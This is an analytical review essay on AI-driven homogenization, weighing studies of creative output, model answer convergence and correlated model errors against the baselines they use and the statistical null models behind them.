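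*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the analysis, reports that people's work was more alike with AI, with a pooled effect of $d = 0.334$. This means average similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen piece made with AI would be closer to its group than a randomly chosen unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The result held up under various changes to the analysis, and publication bias did not explain it.

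The effect is small but seems real. Its size, a third of a standard deviation, is relative to the normal spread of similarity scores, so the loss could be many good ideas or very few. The studies also measured similarity in different ways, mostly with embeddings and sometimes with human raters.

The size of the effect depended on the task. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the analysis sorted the experiments into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art, and that idea generation showed the strongest convergence. Idea generation tasks pose a definite problem, such as how to improve public transport, while divergent thinking tasks are very open, such as listing uses for a paperclip. The stronger convergence may be because people rely more on a chatbot's suggestions when they need a workable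 solution, or because a definite problem has fewer good solutions, in which case some of the convergence could be benign. The pooled figure measures only similarity, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect persists after people stop using AI, which would mean that the people had changed as well as their texts. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), for example, participants who had used ChatGPT for five days kept giving AI-like answers in later tasks without it. But only a few of the pooled studies tested for persistence, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence preliminary. Few of the studies covered music or tools other than language models.

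### Essays that converge in some ways and spread out in others

Even within one population, variety can fall in one respect and rise in another. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, revise each of 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US electoral college under three prompts. The plain prompt was to improve the essay. The structural prompt was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and make the paragraphs more coherent. The rewriting prompt was to produce a new version "in your own way". GPT-5, a larger model, then scored every essay on overall quality and five structural features.

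Quality rose from 2.69 to between 4.23 and 4.74 on a six-point scale. The table shows how the variance of the other scores changed relative to the students' originals.

| Feature | Plain prompt | Structural prompt | Rewriting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connection between parts | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
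| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Logical connection is a good candidate for benign convergence. Under the plain prompt, the least connected third of the essays rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the best connected third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The variance fell because the weakest essays improved more than the strongest ones.

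Originality scores, however, rose from 1.00 to 1.72 for the 505 least original essays and fell from 2.86 to 2.05 for the 34 most original. Some of both changes may be chance, because essays picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. The rest of the drop is a loss for the few students who had departed from the standard template, and the rise in the overall average hides it.

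The reversal for depth of argument is the most striking result, and it appeared on both essay topics. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not intrinsic to it. They may be right, but the variance of a score is a poor measure of variety in content. Two essays with very different scores for depth may make the same argument, one in more detail. If GPT-5-mini added the same counterargument to every essay about the electoral college, the scores could spread out while the essays became more alike. The gains for viewpoints and abstraction were also less consistent than they look, since variety in viewpoints barely changed on the car essays and the variance in abstraction fell slightly on the electoral college essays.

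No students used AI in this study. A student who accepts some changes and rejects others might keep more of the original, or might drift towards the model's style over several rounds. The study also used one OpenAI model to score another's revisions, a weakness that probably affects the quality ratings more than the variances.

### When AI ideas add variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found the opposite of the usual result. In their online experiment, 844 volunteers saw a set of example ideas and then suggested creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. In the control condition, the examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT 3.5, with or without a label saying so. Each new answer became an example for the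 next people in that condition, and the chain restarted after twenty people.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that ideas in the two conditions with many AI examples were more varied than those in the control condition. The effect sizes were 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. AI examples had no detectable effect on how creative the individual ideas were.

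This is probably because the people without AI were copying one another. Each person saw other people's recent ideas and stayed close to them, so variety in the control condition fell as the chains went on. AI examples seem to have interrupted that process by introducing ideas the group was not already repeating. A comparison with people thinking alone might have given a different result.

Unlike in most other experiments, participants saw the AI's ideas mixed with human ones, and they neither asked for those ideas nor worked on them with a chatbot. So the result is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's, because a model's suggestions could make a group more varied when they are one influence among several and less varied when everyone starts from them.

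### One tool in the laboratory, many outside it

In their laboratory experiment, Doshi and Hauser randomly chose which writers could request AI ideas, so the extra similarity is very probably due to that access and not to the kind of person who likes using AI. The experiment measured only the effect of one model, prompted in one way, on people who would otherwise have written alone.

The effect on a population with many tools could be much smaller. Suppose people's unaided ideas sit at 1, 5.5 and 10, with a variance of 13.5. Half the population adopts a tool that moves all their ideas to 2, and the other half adopts one that moves theirs to 9. A laboratory test of either tool would show variety falling to zero. Across the whole population, the variance would fall only to 12.25, because the difference between the tools has replaced most of the difference between the people. If the second tool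 moved its users' ideas to 3 instead, the variance would fall to 0.25.

A great deal therefore depends on how much the tools' answers differ. They may differ little, since Dolan describes a comparison in which answers from 22 chatbots were more alike than answers from 102 people. If so, using many different chatbots would preserve less variety than their number suggests.

Different prompts can matter as much as different tools. The essay study used one prompt at a time, but we can use its published averages and variances to make a rough calculation for a class in which a third of the students used each of the three prompts, with the same decomposition as before but with prompts in place of people. The variance in logical connection would still be about 70% lower than in the original essays. The variance in originality of structure would be about 17% lower, a smaller fall than under any single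 prompt. The variance in depth of argument would be about 27% higher, even though two of the prompts each roughly halved it when used alone.

Data from outside the laboratory reflect the mix of tools and prompts people actually use. De Rooij and Biskjaer's review included comparisons of published essays and artworks from before and after generative AI became common, which showed a small but significant fall in variety. The researchers treat this result as tentative because there were few such studies. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, makes a much larger comparison, using personal statements from 372,793 college applicants. They hypothesized that language models make wording more varied while ideas converge, so a literature could look richer while containing fewer ideas.

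Unlike experiments, comparisons over time cover the population that matters, but they usually can't identify who used AI, and they also pick up every other change over the same period. For example, a shift in who applies to college or in the essay questions could make personal statements more or less alike even if nobody used AI.

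## Less varied than whom or what?

Any claim that a set of answers lacks variety depends on what the answers are measured against. A model that compares time to a river in nine answers out of ten looks repetitive, but if nine people in ten would also choose a river, the model has only reproduced a human habit.

The most useful baseline is usually whatever people would have relied on otherwise, because that is what they stand to lose. Someone who wants a story idea might have come up with one on their own, and someone with a question about Kenyan history might have searched the web. Researchers have used five main reference populations, and each can mislead.

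| Reference population | What the comparison assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | They worked alone, made an effort and resemble the model's users | Some of their variety comes from mistakes, haste or who happened to take part |
| The model before post-training | It was attempting the same task | Some of its variety is text that doesn't answer the question |
| A web search | People would read what the search finds | False and outdated claims add variety |
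| Earlier models | Old and new models do the same job | Size and default settings change along with the date |
| Texts from before chatbots spread | Nothing else has changed | Writers, topics and editorial rules change too |

### Answers to unrelated questions

The best-known study of open-ended answers used none of these five. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) selected 100 prompts with many good answers, such as requests for a motto or a product description, from real conversations with chatbots. The study tested more than seventy models, 25 of them in the main analysis, and drew fifty answers per prompt from each. It computed the cosine similarity (at most 1) between the embeddings of each pair of answers.

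When one model answered the same prompt fifty times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues also paired answers at random from the whole collection, and the similarities all fell between 0.1 and 0.2. Their paper's current text presents this range as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline. That caution is right because most random pairs answer different prompts.

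*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. A random pair of answers might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more alike than those two, whether people or models write them.

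Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original models, shared by Jiang and colleagues. An algorithm grouped the answers to 50 prompts by their embeddings, and, as a check, the language model Claude Fable 5 read and sorted the answers to 15 prompts. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 using the algorithm's groups and 0.70 using Claude's. About 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8 using the algorithm's groups and 20% using Claude's, so a similarity of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

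Some of the effect remains under the new baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for different ideas. The comparison is rough because the chart behind the 61.2% seems to show averages for sets of answers rather than individual pairs. The new baseline may also be too strict. If all models write in one style, even their different ideas will look alike, and the baseline will already include some of the homogenization.

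Jiang and colleagues' most prominent example is a chart of metaphors about time, in which the answers appear to form two groups, about rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the comparisons in the shared answers, 90.2% contained a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% weaving, followed by many rarer comparisons. This corrects the description of the two groups, but the models still don't look varied. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried twelve topics on fifteen mostly newer models, and time was among the least varied, so the example favoured the original claim.

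Neither paper shows what people would have written. Rivers are among the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may have collapsed onto one idea or may be reflecting human usage fairly faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from people online but excluded them because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. The evidence so far suggests that models repeat themselves and one another more than a shared prompt requires, but it doesn't show whether they do so more than people would on the same prompts.

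### People without a chatbot

Comparing single words avoids the trouble with embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave models prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and counted exact matches. The first two versions covered 44 models and 31 prompts, with four runs of each prompt. The third version, from October 2026, covers 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight runs of each. The figures here come from the third version unless stated otherwise.

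In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. When the prompt asked only for a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Asking for a single word doesn't seem to be the cause, since oak was just as dominant when models could reply at any length. The models also aren't simply choosing common words. The favourite averaged 63% of the answers in a category, but it would have averaged 12% if the models had drawn from the same set of answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text.

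Parikh took the human baseline from a published study in which American undergraduates, around 2004, listed as many members of a category as they could. Parikh compared the students' first answers with the models' answers in 20 categories. The study had worded six of these differently, so Parikh put its versions of those questions to the 44 models from the second version. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, against 36% for the students. Only 31% of the students named an oak first.

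It isn't obvious whether a model should count as one person or several. If it counts as one, comparing its eight answers with those of eight people is a poor test, because one person asked eight times to name a tree may well say oak every time. The comparison is better if the model replaces eight people who would each have answered alone, which is the case that matters for a population of users. Parikh also counted each model as one person, with one vote, on the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The effective number of different answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people, so the models agree with one another as well as repeating themselves.

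The human answers also show why more variety isn't always better. About 11% of the students named the tomato as a vegetable, compared with 0.2% of the model answers. A tomato is botanically a fruit, so the models may have avoided a mistake. But the models also rarely named oranges, which are a correct answer. Oranges were the first fruit named by 14% of the students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

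The comparison also depends on which people take part. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers ranged across Japan, France, Canada and others. The students look less varied than the models because they all lived in one country. A worldwide sample in which most people named their own country would have looked far more varied than the models, although each person would have been just as predictable.

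Naming trees is very different from creative work. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, the study Dolan described, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared 22 chatbots with 102 people on three standard creativity tests. Both groups had to list unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a pair of trousers, give a chain of associations from a starting word, and name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. A version of the study later appeared in *PNAS Nexus* as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

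The main comparison used only seven of the models, one from each developer, because models from the same developer might resemble each other for uninteresting reasons. Each model was about as original as a person, slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third, but the models as a group were much less varied than the people. The table gives the average embedding distance between the answers of two people or two models.

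| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Chain of associations | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

Some of this difference could come from the form of the answers rather than their content. If every model writes "making a sculpture" and "making a hat" where people write "sculpture" and "hat", the models' answers will look alike even when their ideas differ. The other two tests fix the form of the answer, but the unusual-uses test doesn't. Wenger and Kenett therefore reworded that test's prompt until the models' answers were about as long as people's, then repeated the analysis with only one-word answers. The distances became 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models.

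The models were still less varied, but the gap had halved, from 0.28 to 0.14. Wenger and Kenett describe the effect of form as small, which fits their results for the reworded prompts but seems to understate it in the one-word comparison. Restricting the answers to single words also discards many ideas, so it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing was due to form.

Paid online participants might hurry or use a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 participants as suspected bots and compared the rest with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots spread. The earlier participants scored higher for originality on all three tests, perhaps because they tried harder. Their answers were slightly more varied on the unusual-uses test and slightly less varied on the other two. This is good evidence that haste and hidden chatbot use don't explain why people's answers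 varied more than chatbots' answers.

The models tested are now old, and their answers became somewhat more varied when the prompt asked for it. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that demanded bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score raised the distance between their answers on unusual uses from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. Such requests may also just replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked the 44 models from the second census for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

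### The model before post-training

Researchers compare a model with its base model to see what post-training changed. But base models continue text and don't reliably answer questions, so researchers have to write an opening for them to complete. How much the completions vary depends heavily on that opening.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested three small base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B) on metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The plain opening was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", with the topic changed as needed. A second version put three familiar metaphors, such as life as a journey, before the plain opening, and a third put "Sure! Happy to help." before it.

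Llama's comparisons for time ranged from rubber bands to worms with the plain opening. With the cheerful opening, 87% of its time metaphors used a river, while 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen's used a thief. Answers converged less on other topics. The most common comparison for hope made up only about a third of each model's answers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn to converge while learning to predict text, and that post-training reveals and amplifies this tendency. They also tried to change Llama's preferences by fine-tuning it on about a thousand examples, including one new metaphor for each topic. When the new metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison accounted for 48–92% of its later answers. When the new metaphor compared the topic to food, such as time to a sandwich, the model didn't learn it. Fortier and colleagues infer that such training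 can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This seems too strong, because the model did learn the food metaphor for time when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

The census gives some support to the weaker claim that base models already have these preferences. Parikh took the six or so most popular answers in each category and checked which one each base model assigned the highest probability. That answer matched the finished models' favourite in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. When the same base models generated answers freely, they gave that favourite at most a quarter of the time, probably in part because they hadn't learned to answer questions. A base model's variety can therefore include a lot of text that no user would want.

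The measured loss of variety from post-training is large when the plain opening is the baseline and much smaller when the cheerful opening is. I don't think either result settles whether the sameness is harmful. A user who always gets the same metaphor has the same complaint whichever stage of training caused it. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since changing post-training may not be enough if the preference was there before it.

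Recent base models are also an imperfect record of human habits. Their training text can include chatbot-style questions and answers, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that this may be why Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the others. Some agreement between models may also arise after base training. Two of the three base models preferred to describe time as a thief, whereas a river was the dominant metaphor in the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. This difference is only a hint, because the studies used different models and prompts.

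### What a web search finds

For factual questions, the natural alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics covering 12 countries. They broke 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims to measure epistemic diversity, which is the diversity of claims about the real world in a system's output.

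Every system was less diverse than a web search, though letting a model retrieve documents before answering could narrow the gap. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since one would expect a larger model to know more.

A model can give more claims without giving more true ones. Under this definition, an invented battle adds as much diversity as a real one unless someone checks the claims and removes it. Suppose a search on some topic turns up 100 different claims, of which 70 are true. A large model gives 60 claims, of which 57 are true, and a small model gives 80, of which 45 are true. The small model is closer to the search in diversity, even though it gives fewer true claims than the large model and 35 false ones to the large model's 3.

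These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because small models tend to make more factual errors. If it holds, the lower diversity of large models would be partly benign, but only partly, because the large model in the example still leaves out at least 13 true claims that the search found. To tell the benign part from the rest, a study would have to count distinct true and false claims separately.

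A search also returns more than most people read. Someone who opens only the first two results may see fewer claims than a chatbot would have given them, so a model can give fewer claims than the full search results contain without narrowing what its users learn. But different people may open different pages, and if they do, the full range of results matters more for what the population learns.

Wright and colleagues found that, on topics specific to one country, what the models had learned in training reflected English-language knowledge more than knowledge in the local language. This is hard to explain as the removal of errors. Some local claims are surely false, but there is no reason to expect English sources to be more reliable about, say, a town's own history.

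### Older models and older texts

Whether models are becoming less varied depends on what one measures. Wright and colleagues found that epistemic diversity had risen substantially over three years. Schaeffer and colleagues tested mostly newer models and found little change in repetition. Average within-model similarity on metaphors was 0.805, consistent with what Jiang and colleagues had reported.

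Parikh measured how unusual each model's answers are among those of all the other models. If the other models gave $N$ answers in a category, and $n$ of them were the word $a$, the surprisal of $a$ in bits is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n+1}{N+V}$$

where $V$ is the number of different answers in the category. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Each extra bit means that an answer is half as likely among the other models. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's small Phi-4.

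GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist over successive releases, while several recent Claude models became less so. Across the six largest families, later releases were somewhat more conformist, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal. But developers release small and large models at different times. When Parikh compared models only within the same size group, small or large, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

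Default settings also change between generations. Among 25 models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. So a new model may look less varied than an old one because its provider turned reasoning on by default.

These findings are compatible, because a newer model could include a wider range of facts in its answers, perhaps because it knows more or writes at greater length, and still name an oak whenever someone asks for a tree. An earlier model is a sensible baseline for someone deciding whether to upgrade, but comparing the two can't show whether either is varied enough.

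As a baseline, texts from before chatbots spread at least have the advantage that no chatbot wrote them. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied over 880,000 texts (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). Their study includes both a trend over time and experiments in which models rewrote existing texts. The trend and the experiments use different baselines, so they need to be considered separately.

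The rewriting experiments compare each text with its own original. The author, topic and occasion stay the same, so the model must have caused the 21–50% fall in the variance of writing complexity. Because the core content largely survived, the fall is mainly evidence about style rather than ideas. As with the student essays, no author could reject the model's changes.

The trend covers what people actually published, but like any comparison over time, it also picks up changes unrelated to chatbots. A decline that began before chatbots spread would point to such causes. A sharper decline among heavy users than among similar people who don't use chatbots would be better evidence that chatbots were responsible.

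The effect found in the rewriting experiments doesn't translate directly into the trend. Suppose a random fifth of writers let a model rewrite their work, and this halves the variance of writing complexity among their texts. If the average complexity of those texts stays the same, the variance across all writers falls by 10%. But if the model also raises their average complexity by one standard deviation of the originals, the difference between rewritten and other texts adds 16% of the original variance, and the total ends up 6% higher than before.

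## How often should independent judges agree?

All the baselines so far came from measuring real people, models or texts. For questions with correct answers, researchers can also calculate a baseline by choosing a null model, a statistical description of how often judges (people or AI models) would agree if only the factors it includes linked them. The simplest null model includes only each judge's accuracy. Agreement above the calculated level is called excess agreement.

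Accurate judges must agree often, even when they are independent. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results match on 82%. If each model were right only half the time, their results would match on 50%. Agreement of 82% may therefore be due to accuracy alone.

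The usual correction is to subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divide by the largest excess that was possible. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, does this for right and wrong answers:

$$k = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of questions that both judges get right or both get wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91% instead, then $k$ = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, which means their agreement exceeds the 82% baseline by half of the maximum possible amount.

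This null model assumes that every question is equally hard, which is almost never true. Suppose instead that both models always get 80% of the questions right, and that each has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 20% right. Each model is still right 90% of the time, but the two now match on all of the easy questions and half of the hard ones, or 90% of the total. Error consistency is 0.44, even though the models answer each question independently.

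A little algebra gives the general rule. If $p_{1i}$ and $p_{2i}$ are the two models' chances of answering question $i$ correctly, and $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the averages, then independent models match at a rate of

$$\bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2) + 2\,\text{Cov}(p_{1i}, p_{2i})$$

The covariance is positive when both models do better on the same questions. In the example it is 0.04, which accounts for the extra 8 percentage points. Shared specialities have the same effect as shared difficulty. Two models that are both better at math than at code will match more often than you would expect from their overall accuracies.

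The distortion grows with the number of judges. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared groups of three commercial systems and found many cases that all three got right and many that all three got wrong. They call outcomes homogeneous when both rates significantly exceed what independence predicts. Three independent systems with 90% accuracy would all fail on 0.1% of cases if every case were equally hard. With the mix of easy and hard cases above, they would all fail on 2.5%, or 25 times as many, even with no link between them. Joint failures beyond the rate predicted by assuming equal difficulty are real, and the people affected may not care about the cause, but the excess is weak evidence that the systems are copies of one another.

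### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Two judges have an obvious reason to agree on the correct answer, but less reason to agree on a particular wrong one, since a four-option question has three wrong answers. Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answer each judge picks. Two models that miss the same half of a test's questions would score a perfect 1 even if they picked different wrong options every time.

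Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used the published answers behind two leaderboards. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

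| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, if models pick wrong options at random | Same wrong answer, observed average | Share of the possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 33.3% | 60% | 40% |
| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42.3% | 34% |

Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options in a good test are more tempting than others. If one wrong option on each HELM question drew about 75% of the mistakes and the other two shared the rest, independent models that both erred would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, which is the observed average. That 60% could come from mistakes that tempt anyone who half remembers the subject, or from mistakes that tempt only systems trained on the same web pages.

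Tempting wrong options can't fully explain the agreement, because some pairs of models agree far more than others. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, which is unsurprising because one is the other with vision added. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between these two models, but it is hard to see how models built separately could agree this often.

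Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which features of a pair of models were associated with more shared errors. On HELM, when both models were wrong, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs with similar accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with a predicted rate 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the accuracy effect was only about 5 points, compared with 6.6 for sharing a company and 7.6 for sharing a basic architecture.

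Better models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Part of the explanation might be benign. As models improve, more of their remaining errors are on the trickiest questions, where one wrong option may seem especially plausible. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce the pattern, because strong models that all gave the true answer would appear to share an error. The regression can't separate these possibilities from the models themselves becoming more alike.

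In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. Between models from different companies, these errors had an average correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much the models' own misjudgments are correlated, because any misjudgment in the human rating enters every model's error. If people and models all made independent misjudgments of the same size, the correlation would still be 0.5.

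### A similarity score that allows for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extends error consistency with a measure called CAPA, which counts different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options instead of only its top choice. For example, two models that split their probability between two options 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 are nearly the same, although their top choices differ.

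The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities, averaged over the set of questions $D$:

$$c^p_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$ of question $x$. The expected agreement is

$$c^p_{exp} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

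where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities on the correct option and $|O(x)|$ is the number of options. The last factor spreads a model's mistakes evenly over the wrong options, which is the same assumption that Kim and colleagues make. CAPA is then $(c^p_{obs} - c^p_{exp})/(1 - c^p_{exp})$, so 0 again means the agreement expected of independent models.

Traditional measures for human raters, such as Cohen's kappa, have the same form but calculate expected agreement from how often each rater uses each category. This works for two doctors who sort scans into "healthy" and "ill", but not for a multiple-choice test, because option B means something different on each question.

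A low CAPA score doesn't prove that two models work differently. Two identical models that give each option of a two-option question a probability of one half score 0, the same as two unrelated models. That score is correct for answers drawn at random, which would match only half the time.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both test collections, and the rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models. These models are now well out of date, and it is an open question whether the trend has continued.

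They also tested whether question difficulty could be responsible. They ranked the questions by how many models got them right and found that average similarity was nearly the same at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty is not a significant confounder. The check is useful but incomplete. Because it averages over weak and strong models, it doesn't show whether strong models would still be more alike than weak ones on equally difficult questions.

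### Adding difficulty to the null model

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, built difficulty into the null model. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly revisiting his own result.

They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing tests. It assigns each test-taker an ability and each question, or item, its own properties, and estimates all of them together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the one-dimensional version, the chance that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly is

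$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier items, and $a_i$ is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates able models from weak ones. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. With $a_i = 1$, a model of ability 1 has a 98% chance on an item with $d_i = 1$ and a 50% chance on an item with $d_i = -1$. A model of ability 0 has chances of 84% and 16%.

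Given these parameters, the null model treats the models' answers as independent. Jo and colleagues score each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not, and subtract the predicted probability. They measure excess agreement by correlating the remainders across items for each pair of models. The correlation is positive if two models keep failing together on items that both were likely to get right.

They used nearly the same two sources as Kim and colleagues. The HELM data now covered 72 models, and the Hugging Face data covered 451 models and 11,994 questions. To track which mistake a model made, they treated every answer option as a separate item, so the 14,042 HELM questions became 56,168 items. A model gets an item right by choosing the option if it is correct or by not choosing it if it is wrong. A tempting wrong option therefore counts as a difficult item, which lets the method account for tempting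 wrong answers as well as hard questions.

Jo and colleagues compared four null models: Kim and colleagues' baseline, Goel and colleagues' baseline, an item response theory model with $d_i$ set to zero for every item, and the full model. The first three gave broadly similar results, with widespread positive correlations. Under the full model, the correlations shrank substantially in both datasets, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The result was much the same when each question counted as one item, so it doesn't depend on splitting up the options.

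The slightly negative values probably come from the estimation procedure, not from models avoiding one another's mistakes. The procedure estimates each item's difficulty from the same answers it then tries to explain, so the remainders on an item must roughly balance. If some models are above the prediction, others will be below it.

### Similar models can hide their similarity

The procedure measures an item's difficulty only by how many of the models failed on it, and they may have failed because they are alike. The results therefore may not mean that models are much less alike than earlier studies suggested.

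Ten nearly identical models will all be right or all be wrong on almost every question. The procedure can describe the first kind of question as very easy and the second as very hard, and it will then predict almost every answer. It leaves unexplained only the rare answers where one model departs from the others, and these look like independent noise. The models therefore appear independent, because the procedure has attributed their agreement to the difficulty of the questions.

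Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows this. They kept the full null model but changed which language models it covered. When it covered only OpenAI's models from HELM, which presumably share training data and methods, they found no excess agreement beyond noise. Excess agreement among the OpenAI models appeared as they added models from other companies.

In a second test, the researchers used simpler prediction programs so they could control how closely related the programs were. They trained 57 of them to predict from census-type data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, 15 were small neural networks, and two used logistic regression. When analyzed alone, the random forests seemed uncorrelated. Adding the other types revealed their similarity, because some cases that had looked hard turned out to be hard mainly for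 random forests. The difficulty estimates, which had clustered at very easy and very hard, also became more evenly spread.

Jo and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. Let $h$ measure how varied the items and models are in the direction in which they vary least. Suppose an alternative set of abilities and difficulties gives predictions within a total error of $\varepsilon$ of the best fit. For small $\varepsilon$, and under mild conditions, its distance from a set that fits exactly as well as the best one is at most

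$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{h}}\,\varepsilon$$

for some constant $C$. When $h$ is small, very different accounts of the abilities and difficulties can fit the data almost equally well, so any conclusion about excess agreement that depends on them is fragile. Making $h$ four times larger halves the bound.

More variety isn't always better, though. In the last step of the income test, the researchers added 25 artificial models, each with a fixed probability of succeeding on any case. Such models find every case equally hard, so including enough of them will make hard cases look ordinary. Real models that fail on those cases because they are hard will then appear to share a weakness. Someone who wanted to find excess agreement could therefore produce it by adding models that guess.

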